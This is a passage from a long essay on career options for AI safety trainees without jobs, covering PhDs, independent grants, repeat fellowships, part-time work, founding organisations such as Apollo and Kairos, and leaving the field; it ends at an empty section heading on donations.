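Employers told MATS that senior researchers were in short supply. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, the vast majority of research leads have doctorates. That may be partly because universities select promising people.

*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* also makes a practical case for doctorates to people who have just finished MATS or ARENA and have no firm plans. A funded doctorate provides several years of income, a supervisor, computing power, colleagues and about as much freedom as independent research. The degree helps with employers that can't easily judge technical skill, such as government agencies, and anyone who wants to become a professor needs one. One reader added that studying in the United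 States is among the easiest ways for a foreigner to get long-term permission to work there.

Replaceability also favours the doctorate. When a safety organisation hires one applicant, it usually turns down another who cares about safety too. A doctoral student who cares about safety may take a place that would otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in the subject, so the field gains a researcher it would not have had. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* makes this argument, which is more persuasive coming from someone who quit a German doctorate.

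80,000 Hours thinks that getting into a top-20 machine-learning PhD programme probably requires a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Some MATS fellows have published that much, but someone who has only done a bootcamp almost certainly hasn't, and might first need to spend a year or two as a research assistant.

### What can go wrong

A doctoral student depends heavily on one supervisor, who may have little interest in safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, who says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Attitudes are changing, but one reader of Gleave and colleagues' essay worried that academics willing to supervise safety research were leaving for industry.

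A doctorate may not offer the promised freedom to choose one's research either, because some professors hire students for a specific project funded by a grant. Before accepting, a trainee can ask current students how often the supervisor rejects their ideas. Outside funding may also help. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* pays for graduate study and considers applicants whose existing funding restricts their research topic or requires them to teach.

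Even a good supervisor may not teach a doctoral student which problems matter for safety. Gleave and colleagues say that a doctorate trains people to predict whether a project will work, but does very little to help them judge whether the result would reduce risk. They suggest spending time at an AI safety office or doing an internship with a safety team. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* is more pessimistic and predicts that most academic papers will have no effect on the world, partly because academics don't hear about the problems companies face.

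Universities also have far less computing power than frontier AI companies and can't look inside those companies' unreleased models. In *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, a former student describes regularly dropping ideas for this reason, but thinks interpretability, red-teaming and benchmarks remain feasible. In *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?*, Bhalgat warns that a large new model may solve a student's problem halfway through the degree, and recommends topics likely to stay relevant, such as evaluation and safety.

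A student whose supervisor is indifferent to safety could also spend years making models more capable. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens to people who came for safety reasons. On the earlier estimate that a year of work by an average conference author brings powerful AI forward by about an hour and a half, a five-year doctorate would bring it forward by about seven hours. That is small unless her thesis is on something like more efficient training, which every company could use once she published it. For most students, the bigger loss would be five years that could have gone to safety work. In many departments, they could avoid that loss by choosing a mainstream topic that 80,000 Hours counts as potentially valuable for safety, such as interpretability or hidden backdoors, whether or not their supervisor calls it safety research.

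Gleave and colleagues describe graduate students' mental health as "notoriously bad", though they suspect that independent researchers' mental health may be just as bad.

### How the decision depends on timelines

80,000 Hours says a doctorate takes four to six years. A trainee who applies in December 2026 would start in autumn 2027 and finish between 2031 and 2033. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland updated their forecasts for an automated coder, an AI that could take over the programming at an AI company. Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, the end of the trainee's first year, and Lifland's was mid-2030, the end of her third. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, in results published in June 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), at least 17 years after she would finish.

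The two forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest, because they are about different milestones. The institute's definition of AGI requires an AI to outdo a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than automating programming. The institute's date also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. An automated coder would leave some research for people to do. Choosing problems, which a doctorate teaches, might be the last part to be automated. But if AI took over the rest of AI research soon after programming, she could graduate with little left to contribute.

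Gleave and colleagues think it takes about five years to become a research lead, so the path looks unattractive if transformative AI is less than five years away and much better if it is ten. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose the degree takes five years, during which she does a fraction *f* of the safety work she would otherwise have done. Afterwards she does *m* times as much each year as she would have without the degree. The doctorate then breaks even (5*m* − 5*f*)/(*m* − 1) years after she starts. For a start in autumn 2027, that gives these dates:

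| Yearly output after the degree | No safety work during the degree | Half as much as otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 2042 | 2037 |
| 2 times as much | 2037 | 2035 |
| 3 times as much | 2035 | 2034 |

The doctorate is the worse choice in every case if useful human research ends soon after either Kokotajlo's or Lifland's date, and the better choice in every case if the experts' median is right. For someone who expects powerful AI in the mid-2030s, it matters a great deal whether she can work on safety during the degree.

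An unplaced trainee may not face this trade-off. If her alternative is a software job at a bank, she might do at least as much safety work during a doctorate, so the doctorate wouldn't put her behind however short timelines are. This is the best reason to accept 80,000 Hours' claim that the decision doesn't depend much on timelines. 80,000 Hours also points out that doctoral work can be as useful as anything else people do early in their careers, and thinks that a person's fit for the work usually matters more than the delay. The argument is much weaker for a thesis unrelated to safety. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* grants that a doctorate taken purely to build skills looks worse if timelines are very short. It adds that short timelines probably mean today's methods are enough to build AGI, and the leading models are harder to study at a university.

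Trainees also need to consider the range of dates when powerful AI might arrive, not only the median. One reader of Gleave and colleagues' essay objected that someone who expects transformative AI within ten years should start useful research now, because it might arrive next year. But the uncertainty can also favour a doctorate. Suppose a trainee gives a 90% chance to powerful AI arriving in autumn 2030 and 10% to autumn 2050. She expects to do half as much safety work during the degree as she would without it, and twice as much afterwards. With the doctorate, she loses the equivalent of a year and a half of work in the first case and gains fifteen and a half years in the second, so on average she gains very slightly. This calculation probably overstates the benefit of the doctorate, because it assumes that she would never catch up without the degree and that a year of work in 2029 is worth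 no more than a year in 2045. If powerful AI arrives in 2030, research done just beforehand could be worth far more.

She doesn't have to decide everything in December. Applying takes a few days to a few weeks of work and costs around $80 per programme in fees, and she can keep looking for jobs until the course begins. She can also leave later, although *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that this may upset her supervisor and harm the safety community. Before starting, the person who quit in Germany had planned to reconsider partway through, and found that this made it easier to leave.

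Applying for a doctorate makes sense for most unplaced trainees who want to do research and have good references. Accepting an offer is easy to justify if the supervisor will let the trainee work on safety. Otherwise, it makes sense only if the trainee has no better option or thinks powerful AI is probably at least ten years away.

### Living on a grant

*Some advice on independent research* explains that independent research is an awkward option because organisations want to hire people who can design a good research agenda and carry it out alone, and people who can't yet do that are likely to struggle on their own. Exceptions include someone whose agenda no organisation is pursuing, or who needs a few months between jobs.

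Independent research can be a very good life when it works. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, a 29-year-old researcher reports making about $90,000 a year and choosing every project. Each grant application took about a day, and an answer typically came within a month. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes giving up after four years of trying to become an alignment researcher. The writer had nine months of funding in and around 2019, then applied to two funds, and both said no.

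Coefficient Giving takes grant applications all year and aims to review them within six weeks. It asks for a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a short budget and a CV. One of its examples is a physicist who wants six months to teach herself machine learning and try some interpretability projects. Grantees have to report any other income, and Coefficient Giving may change the size or length of the grant in response.

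The Long-Term Future Fund, the other well-known source of small grants, used to support many individuals. It published a fictionalised list of borderline applications to show donors what more money would buy, and one was for a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. In 2026 EA Funds, which ran it, announced that it was closing the fund after more than 820 grants worth almost $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million, enough to support 16 people for a year at the MATS stipend if it paid for nothing else. The new fund hopes to raise much more and particularly wants to help new organisations. EA Funds acknowledges that people who can't get money in time may choose a doctorate or a safer job instead.

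A grant doesn't come with colleagues or a supervisor. Gleave and colleagues think most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that occasional comments on a document are not enough. In a discussion under *So you want to contribute to AI governance research*, an independent researcher describes abandoning a project at the planning stage because another paper had already covered it. Someone in a research group might have heard about that paper sooner. The researcher also found it hard, without a mentor, to tell whether a question was worth asking or whether the method was right.

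*Some advice on independent research* describes how a typical funded project ends. The researcher makes some progress, runs into trouble and cuts the project down twice. As the money runs out, she publishes unfinished work, gets a few kind comments and moves on. She can reduce this risk by showing a short plan to a senior researcher before she starts and by finding a collaborator. If she mainly wants a job, she may do better to replicate an important published experiment than to attempt something original, because an employer can judge a replication more easily.

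Job security is poor even for people who do well. *Grantees how do you structure your finances and career* asks how solo researchers deal with tax, healthcare and pensions, and notes that there are few answers online. Someone on a six-month grant has to start looking for the next one after about four months.

A trainee doing independent research is effectively unemployed if she lives on savings, gets no feedback and would drop the project for any safety role. She should probably count those months as part of her job search. They can still be useful, but she has reason to set a date after which she will do something else.

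Other trainees have a short grant that pays them while they look for work. Coefficient Giving funded Bryce Cai for three to six months to move into AI safety research. He had planned to work through introductory projects, but an internship at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, came up and led to a full-time job testing AI models. He thinks the move would have taken several months longer without the grant. His case shows how such a grant can help, but because funders publicise their successes, it doesn't show how often this happens.

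### Are repeat fellowships a waste?

Christopher Clay found that 11.1% of the fellows he traced went on to another fellowship, which he thought didn't seem very efficient. A second place takes mentoring time and funding that could have gone to a newcomer. If a trainee repeats much the same experience because nobody has offered her a job, the programmes are spending a lot of money to support her while she waits for one.

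One reader replied that a fellowship provides money and supervision for a career change, and that some people need about six months instead of three. This argument is more convincing, since doctors and lawyers train for years and two ten-week fellowships add up to only 20 weeks.

The differences between programmes support this reading. At ERA, 20.2% of fellows did another fellowship afterwards and 9.5% had done one before. At MATS it was the other way round, with 6.9% afterwards and 15.1% before. People seem to be moving from programmes that suit beginners to ones that expect more, as they would in a sensible training system. Thirteen people had moved directly between ERA and GovAI, though Clay doesn't say how many went in each direction.

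Extensions also distort the comparison. A fellow who stays at MATS for another year counts as doing one fellowship, while someone who spends ten weeks at ERA and ten at GovAI counts as doing two. Pivotal now offers up to six months of extra funding after its nine-week programme, and it accepted about 90% of those who applied from its last cohort. As more programmes do this, the number of repeat fellowships could fall without anyone finding a job sooner.

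A repeat rate of 11.1% seems consistent with a transition of fairly normal length, though it is probably an underestimate because Clay included people who were still on their first fellowship. Data on how many repeat fellows had a safety role a year after their second fellowship would settle the question. A second fellowship is worth doing if it adds something employers will notice, such as a published paper or a mentor whose team is hiring, but a third would need a very good explanation.

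### Safety work beside an ordinary job

Some people think trainees spend too much time on applications. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who spent most of seven months in 2025 applying for jobs and fellowships, and found it discouraging. It recommends choosing a risk, finding out who is already working on it and offering them specific help for free. The advice is for people who have savings, can motivate themselves and expect powerful AI soon.

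Most unplaced trainees need an income, so the replies about part-time work are more useful to them. One reader thought most people could find four to eight hours a week alongside a job. Another, who could not afford to leave paid work, had organised mentoring programmes and led a project at AI Safety Camp part-time. Six hours a week for 50 weeks comes to 300 hours, or about three-quarters of a full-time ten-week fellowship. That is enough to repeat an experiment or maintain a tool that other researchers use, but probably too little for original research in a fast-moving area, where somebody working full-time is likely to get the result first.

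Part-time work can also lead to a job, because a useful project is better evidence of independence than another cover letter. One person who replied had handed over an organisation, which runs a directory of AI safety resources, to a competent volunteer. But it would be a mistake to stop applying altogether. One reader suggested spending roughly 80% of the available time on projects and 20% on applications, which is probably closer to the right balance.

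Several replies were about money. One person had worked full-time on AI risk for five years without a salary and had spent most of their savings. Others had seen people with dependent families pressed to give up jobs or degrees. Another suggested having at least six months' more money than the plan requires, and advised against working unpaid instead of taking a first job. Volunteers are also better suited to some work, such as fixing an organisation's website, where they can do little damage. A volunteer who lobbies politicians without experience or contacts could make things harder for people who have both.

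A trainee who plans to work this way should choose a day job that leaves her time for safety work. A job with regular hours would leave her more time than a better-paid one at a start-up.

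## Founding a new organisation

A trainee with a good project and no employer can start an organisation to carry it out. This gives her a job and, if the organisation grows, may create jobs for other trainees. People who favour this path think the field has too few organisations to employ the people it trains, and that more job applications can't solve this.

### Why more founders might help

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, argues that a shortage of founders and training programmes is the main constraint on the field's growth, because a good founder makes room for many researchers, while an ordinary hire adds one. Applications to MATS are growing by 50% a year from mentors and even faster from fellows, but the number of researchers in the field is growing by only 25%. Kidd talks of making the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take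 growth of 33% to 78% a year. At 25% a year, it would become about six times larger.

Kidd blames the shortage partly on temperament. People who worry about AI catastrophe tend to be sceptical and cautious, which doesn't help them win over investors or release a rough first product. Researchers also get more status in the field than founders, and often better pay and access to the offices where funders spend time. He admits that the essay contains many "hot takes" and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest.

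Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, argued in March 2026 that many people who only just get hired by large safety employers would do more good by founding a capacity-building organisation, which brings people into the field and trains them, or by joining one early enough to shape its strategy. The employers she lists include Apollo Research, METR, GovAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams. Someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on safety roughly doubles their own contribution, provided the friend would not have joined the field anyway.

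Bergal's main evidence is a 2023 survey of people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named a programme or organisation that her team funded. That suggests such programmes matter, but the survey leaves out people who attended the same programmes and went into other work. Bergal also says she has no rigorous way to compare this work with research. When she put her claim about recent hires to Buck Shlegeris, he said he didn't know how many of them could found an organisation, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

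Her argument applies less well to trainees without a role, because those employers have not hired them. It also concerns organisations that mostly produce more candidates. Kairos (2026), the nonprofit that runs SPAR, had 12 staff when it expected to accept well over 500 people into SPAR's next round. Another training programme for junior researchers could worsen their competition for jobs. A new research organisation would help more, and so would a programme that trained people for the jobs employers struggle to fill.

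### From an idea to a first hire

Finding a co-founder is easier after a fellowship. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that founders need to know and trust each other. MATS let him and others see how their peers worked before anyone had to commit. In the 2024 alumni survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS. Few collaborators become co-founders, but someone who has spent three months sharing an office with 50 researchers has better options than someone who has only met potential co-founders online.

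Kidd advises founders to write a one-page pitch explaining how the organisation would reduce risk, and to show it to friends, forums and a network of AI safety founders. Writing the pitch takes very little effort, and feedback may expose a weak idea at this stage instead of a year later.

Founders then need money. Coefficient Giving accepts proposals for new organisations, and the Transformative AI Fund particularly wants to support them. Founders can also approach investors if the organisation could plausibly earn revenue. Two founders and one employee on $105,000 each, the bottom of Kairos's pay range for generalists, would cost $315,000 a year before taxes, rent and computing. That is about seven times the average grant from the old Long-Term Future Fund. Many founders will therefore have to live on a stipend or savings at first and show some progress before they can hire anyone.

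A charitable project also needs a legal body to receive its grants. A *fiscal sponsor* is an existing charity that accepts money on a project's behalf and usually handles its payroll and accounts, so the founders don't have to set up their own charity. Leaving a sponsor can be complicated. When Apollo became a company, it hired an outside firm to value its intellectual property and paid the nonprofit a fair market price, according to Luthien, a younger organisation making a similar change. A founder who may later want to run a company should ask a sponsor at the outset who will own the work.

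The founders then need a result that a funder can judge. PRISM Eval, co-founded by a MATS alumnus, built a tool that automatically finds ways to make AI models misbehave, and presented it at the Paris AI summit. For a training programme, the result might be ten graduates whom employers wanted to hire.

New organisations often need a second round of funding before they can hire anyone besides their founders. Kairos began in mid-2024 and had only three staff in January 2026. It grew to 12 during that year, raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years, and aimed for 18 staff by December. It was hiring for ten roles, with generalist salaries of up to $145,000, or $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Founders can create good jobs, but even this successful organisation took about a year and a half to create more than a few, so one that starts now will do little for trainees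 who need work this winter.

### Programmes for founders in 2026

Support for founders grew quickly in 2026, partly because funders and programmes decided that researchers were no longer in shortest supply. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, named founders among the hardest people to find. They counted roughly seven fellowships for non-research work, producing about 300 fellows a year.

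Kairos and Constellation responded with the Generator Residency, which ran from 15 June to 28 August 2026 with 15 to 30 planned places. Residents spent the first few weeks writing and refining pitches, then carried out a project with a budget and advice from people at established organisations. Suggested projects included a specialist conference, recruitment systems for small nonprofits and a shared fund for computing costs. Some residents could continue for another three months with a stipend, office and housing. A project could become a new organisation or move into an existing one, which seems sensible because many useful projects don't need a permanent institution. The organisers hoped to place most residents who wanted a job within a year, so it is too early to judge their success.

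MATS opened a founding and field-building track in the same year. The first cohort ran for ten weeks in autumn, and the winter cohort runs for 12 weeks, from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS is offering winter fellows $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 in autumn. Fellows on non-technical tracks also get up to $8,000 a month for computing. The usual funded extension could pay a founder until a first grant arrives. Winter applications closed on 6 September, and MATS does not give an acceptance rate for the track.

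Entry requirements for MATS's *Founding & Field-Building* track vary by mentor. One mentor wants applicants to have led a safety training programme or to have impressive experience elsewhere, such as five years at a top consultancy with faster promotion than usual. Another accepts a wide range of backgrounds and gives fellows a week or two to choose a project. Halcyon, which funds and invests in new organisations, accepts rough ideas but expects fellows to build something during the programme. The track is therefore open to some recent trainees, but it isn't designed for people who have run out of other options.

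Incubators help people who already have an idea and perhaps a team. Catalyze Impact presented 11 organisations from one winter programme. They included TamperSec, which makes security hardware for AI chips, More Light, which protects insiders at AI companies, and Netholabs, which works on emulating whole brains. Seldon Lab has reached its second batch of start-ups. Kairos plans to open its own incubator, Kairos Labs, in early 2027 because it thinks existing ones give non-technical projects too little support. Before accepting a place, a founder should ask whether the incubator gives grants or takes shares, since giving up shares would commit her to running a company.

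### What happened to six organisations

Apollo Research is the best-known success. Hobbhahn paused a doctorate in machine learning, joined MATS in early 2023 and decided that deceptive AI was the biggest problem and that nobody was testing for it. Apollo started in May 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy and others. In January 2026 it left its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission written into its charter. Apollo Research (2026) said it would spend more on research and evaluation while a separate team built products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. By autumn it had a San Francisco office, and *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026) announced further hiring in research, policy and national security. Some of these are the kind of job unplaced trainees are looking for.

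Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, grew out of two conferences that its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, helped organise while he was at MATS. In the alumni survey, a Timaeus founder said that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Hobbhahn makes a stronger claim, that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS. Both founders are guessing, but Hobbhahn's claim is easier to believe because he also describes how the fellowship brought his team together.

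Decode Research began more recently, and MATS counted it among the successes of the 2024 extension. One of the 36 fellows (about 3%) had founded an organisation, though others may have done so after the follow-up survey.

Leap Laboratories began as a spin-out of MATS. Its former chief scientific officer now manages research at MATS in London, so start-up experience can lead to the kind of established safety job that was hard to get before. PRISM Eval co-founder Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had tested GPT-4 for METR as a contractor, is instead founding a second company, WeaveMind, at Seldon Lab.

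Thomas Larsen, who had attended two MATS cohorts, founded the Center for AI Policy to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. In 2025 its director, Green-Lowe, appealed for money because the usual donors had declined to fund it and it would otherwise close within 30 days. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that it had shut down for lack of funding. The center later acknowledged hiring mistakes, but also blamed funders for preferring research and setting too high a bar for advocacy. Larsen now works at the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about AI.

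None of these founders seems to have done badly afterwards, but MATS chooses which alumni to feature on its website, and it would be unlikely to include a founder who had spent her savings on a little-known organisation.

### How many trainees become founders

The claim that 10% of MATS alumni co-founded a start-up in AI safety or security comes from a MATS figure that originally covered only active start-ups and people who graduated before 2025. MATS dropped both restrictions a few months later. It also uses "start-up" loosely, to include research organisations such as Timaeus.

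The word "active" means the original figure leaves out founders whose organisations had closed. Larsen would presumably not count unless he had started something else. The share of alumni who tried to found an organisation is probably higher than 10%, but nobody can work out a survival rate without knowing how many organisations failed. The figure also counts people, so an organisation with three co-founders from MATS adds three to the total.

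The table gives a rough estimate of how many jobs might be involved, assuming two MATS founders per organisation. MATS had about 157 alumni from its first four cohorts and about 450 by autumn 2025, so the number who graduated before 2025 was between those figures.

| | If 157 alumni had graduated | If 450 alumni had graduated |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders of active organisations | 16 | 45 |
| Organisations | 8 | about 22 |
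| Employees, at 5 each | 40 | about 110 |
| Employees, at 20 each | 160 | about 440 |

MATS doesn't publish staff numbers for these organisations, so the last two rows are only illustrations. Even the largest total, which took more than three years to reach, is about a fifth of the number of people Zurek expects to finish fellowships in 2026. Many of the jobs would also go to senior people or specialists. To close the gap, MATS alumni would have to found organisations far more often or build much larger ones.

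The figure also doesn't show whether the founders had looked for a job first. Hobbhahn had a doctorate to return to, so he was not an unplaced trainee. A more useful figure for an unplaced trainee would be the share of people in her position who tried to found an organisation and were still being paid two years later.

### Could existing employers use the talent instead?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, agrees that many more people should found organisations. But in his reply to Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, he calls the arguments for it quite weak. He says growth alone is not a reason to found something new, because people who simply want to make the field larger can join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, which can absorb a great deal of talent and help to attract more. He doesn't recommend this, since he thinks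 the results at many such organisations would be quite bad. Kidd replied that a great founder would still do more for the field's growth by starting a research organisation or training programme.

There is some evidence that existing organisations have room to grow. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes FAR.AI's plans to expand its research significantly. But money doesn't quickly fix the shortage of senior people to supervise juniors. Habryka may be right about experienced researchers, whom these employers would be glad to have, but wrong about recent trainees.

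A new organisation faces the same shortage of supervisors. If it hires its first senior researcher from METR, METR has one fewer person to supervise its own juniors. The field gains supervision only if the founder becomes a good supervisor or attracts experienced people from outside the field. There may be some unused supervisors, since MATS accepted only 27% of the people who applied to mentor in its winter 2026 programme. Some of those it rejected might run a small team well, but MATS presumably had reasons for preferring the applicants it accepted.

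Habryka's more important objection is that founders need good judgement, because a safety organisation can keep raising money for work that reduces no risk, whereas an ordinary start-up soon finds out whether customers want its product. He therefore wants founders who understand the problem well enough to notice when they are going wrong, and who have shown this by writing publicly or by working for a long time with someone who understands it. Another reader warned that people recruited to a hard problem often drift to an easier, useless one, so founders may increase the amount of useful work by less than they expect.

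Kidd thinks founders should test their ideas thoroughly but don't all need to publish research, though founders of research organisations should often be leading papers. Habryka's standard seems right for anyone choosing a research agenda, but too strict for someone setting up a payroll service or a conference, whose users can soon tell whether it works. A reader also asked how anyone could identify good strategic judgement. Funders have to judge this in every application, and a few published arguments would at least give them something to assess.

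### Whether an unplaced trainee is ready to lead

A trainee who was rejected by employers because she couldn't yet work independently has a good reason not to start an organisation. As a founder she would have even less supervision, and would have to raise money, manage people and keep accounts as well as do the research. An hour a week with a mentor wouldn't make up for that.

A rejection doesn't always mean that the employer thought a trainee was incapable. She may have been the second-best of 200 applicants for one place, or have applied for research jobs when her strength was organising people. Openings for generalists attract few suitable applicants, so someone who would be an average researcher might do much better in one of those roles.

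According to Bergal's essay, for example, two research organisations turned Kidd down before he joined the MATS pilot programme. As a fellow, he wrote the organisers a document explaining how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to join the team. Full-time students at Stanford started MATS. Bergal thinks training programmes and events can be useful without being exceptionally good, which makes them more suitable for beginners than a research organisation whose value depends on choosing the right problem.

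These examples date from when the field was much smaller and had fewer established competitors. A trainee can test her ability on a smaller scale by running one workshop or managing a project for an existing nonprofit. If it goes well, she will have something to show funders and employers. She could also join a young organisation as an early employee, which Bergal recommends as well as founding. She would earn a salary while learning from other people's mistakes.

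An organisation's failure can harm people besides its founder. Green-Lowe warned that closing the Center for AI Policy would damage its relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. Kidd thinks most safety start-ups are unlikely to do serious harm, with exceptions such as a badly run advocacy group. This view seems fair for a small research project, but a trainee with no political experience should be much more careful about founding a lobbying organisation than a reading group.

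One reader of Bergal's essay suggested insurance for people who try to build up the field and fail. Funders would promise them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they couldn't find another decent job. The reader expected most of them to find one within months, so the scheme might cost little. It would make founding possible for people without savings, but funders would have to choose carefully whom to insure.

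### Depending on a few funders

Many small safety organisations rely on the same few donors. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its support for Kairos averages $25 million a year, about a sixth of that, so most of the new jobs at Kairos presumably depend on one funder's next decision. The Center for AI Policy believed that a large funder disliked advocacy, and a founder in that position may find few others to ask. Funders can also encourage an organisation to grow faster than it can manage. One reader of the Kairos announcement warned that Kairos was taking on too much and should be ready to dismiss people if it had grown too fast.

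The number of large donors is growing. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. Macroscopic Ventures planned to donate $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to donate $20 million to $40 million. Bergal's readers expect large donations from people who have become rich at Anthropic. FAR.AI already has several major funders, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it would probably survive losing one.

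Having more donors helps only if they decide independently. If they all ask the same few experts about each proposal, one unfavourable opinion can still force an organisation to close. A founder can protect her staff by keeping six months' salaries in reserve and applying to a second funder well before the first grant ends. She will have to hire more slowly, which is frustrating when trainees need jobs, but that is better than hiring someone and closing three months later.

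### When safety is the product

Revenue makes an organisation less dependent on donors, but customers may want something other than safety. Andon Labs, itself a start-up, acknowledges that AI safety companies have few possible customers and suggests charging each one more. If most of those customers are frontier AI companies, the founder will be under pressure to build whatever helps them sell better models.

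Habryka expects many young founders to make *reinforcement learning environments*, which are practice tasks for training AI models. They might call these safety products, but AI companies can use them to train more capable models. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within one or two years. Kidd's count is reassuring about the past, but it is weak evidence of what founders will do now that they can make much more money.

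Supporters of for-profit safety work compare it with cybersecurity, an industry now worth $300 billion. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* argues that the internet economy can grow because cybersecurity makes people trust it, and that AI needs similar protection or "the acceleration everyone wants will stall". This is a good argument for investors, but it will worry anyone who wants AI progress to slow down, because a product that prevents harm can also help a company release powerful models sooner.

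Rosenblatt, who runs the company AE Studio, accepts that founders may work on what appeals to investors instead of what matters most. He hopes investors who care about AI safety will think further ahead than most, and says the few who exist already do. Founders can also write protections into a company's rules. Apollo reserves two board seats for independent directors who look after its mission. At Luthien, the founders' shares carry seven times the usual votes, and the charter provides for a director chosen by an outside guardian, but the company has put off filling that seat.

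Extra votes protect founders from investors but don't stop founders from changing their own minds. An independent director is a better safeguard, if someone appoints one who is willing to refuse profitable work. The hardest test would come when safety and sales conflict. For example, a monitoring product that leads a customer to switch off its most useful AI agent may be what the founder set out to build, but it will be harder to sell than one that helps the agent do more work.

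## Leaving the field, giving money and coming back

A trainee who hasn't found a safety role and is tired of applying can take a job outside AI safety. She may be better at that work, she will have a steady income, and few safety employers will notice one fewer applicant. She can still donate to safety work, or return to the field later with more experience.

### Reasons to stop applying

*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews with experienced applicants and people on the hiring side. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. If each application took two hours, the total was 1,340 hours, or about eight months of full-time work. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people in a round who looked ready to advance.

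If the abilities of those 20 people follow a bell curve and the employer can identify the best, a 21st applicant of the same standard has about a 5% chance of getting the job. On average, her application raises the ability of the person hired by only about 2% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ. With five qualified applicants, a sixth would raise it nearly five times as much. This is a good argument for leaving a crowded applicant pool, but it also supports applying for jobs with fewer qualified applicants.

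The same interviewees described posts that stay empty for months and candidates with impressive CVs who did badly in trial tasks. Someone who can do one of those jobs is worth far more than the calculation suggests. The argument for leaving is therefore much stronger for a trainee who never gets past the first stage than for one who keeps reaching the final interview.

Repeated rejections are also evidence about a trainee's chances with other employers. The organisers of Lateral Workshop, a three-day event for experienced professionals who want to move into AI safety, wrote in their announcement that the field is insular enough for rejections to be correlated, which adds to the financial risk of changing careers. Suppose half of all applicants have a 10% chance with each application and the other half have no chance, because every employer wants something they lack. A newcomer who doesn't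 know which group she is in has a 5% chance with her first application. After 20 rejections, her chance with the next one is about 1%. Real applicants don't divide so neatly, but someone who has had 20 rejections and no interviews has good reason to change her plans.

Comparative advantage is a more positive reason to leave the field. A trainee has a comparative advantage in the work where she does best relative to other people who could do it, which may not be the work she cares about most. *I'm leaving AI alignment* is by someone who knew more than most young alignment researchers about making good software, writing well and working professionally. He knew less about mathematics, machine learning and research methods, which seemed to matter more for getting results. He enjoyed software partly because he could tell when it worked, but in research he always doubted whether he was doing anything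 useful.

Money matters too. He had settled on $5,000 a month for his research, and that had to cover his social insurance and any gaps between grants. Davidson, commenting on the shortage of generalists, thinks that people who must spend months proving themselves at their own expense often go back to less useful work to support themselves. This is most likely for people with children or a mortgage, who may also have the experience employers want.

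A harsher argument is that some people in AI safety do harm. One reader of *Changing the world for the worse* thinks the world would be better off if a number of them stopped working on AI entirely. For someone who suspects their own work does harm, the years already invested in it are not reason enough to stay.

### What leavers describe

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by a former software developer who hoped to help machine-learning researchers and policymakers understand each other. The writer took a master's degree in Canada, sent a senior official summaries of safety research every couple of weeks, and finished with a government internship. They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and for vacancies at every organisation they could find that was linked to the International AI Safety Report. A year after the internship ended, they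 had not had any interviews.

People who seemed well placed to judge had called the writer "super-qualified". But they had no job to offer, so their encouragement was poor evidence of what an employer would do. The writer also blames a lack of hard policy experience and a mistaken assumption that an obvious need would mean jobs. They entered the field through a master's degree rather than a fellowship, and Canada has few jobs in it, so a MATS fellow in London might do better. The writer doesn't expect to regret trying, but a year was a long time to put their life on hold.

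Some people leave after entering the field. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* describes a member of the Generator Residency who arrived with good contacts and was fairly sure of making a major life change to work on safety. The resident burned out quickly, moved back towards a conventional career and dropped some of the safety work they had already been doing. They already found it hard to separate work from the rest of life, and in Berkeley their colleagues talked about AI over lunch and their housemates did so at home. Long hours didn't seem to explain the burnout.

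The same essay cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 68% had trouble switching off from work and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The sample was small and self-selected, and the 45% figure doesn't measure how many people actually cut back or left.

Alumni surveys are also most likely to miss people who have left the field. Those who publish an account of leaving are unusual, because they still care enough to write for the community they are quitting. Their accounts are good evidence of why somebody might leave, but they don't show how many people leave or how most of them feel about it five years later.

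### What a donation pays for

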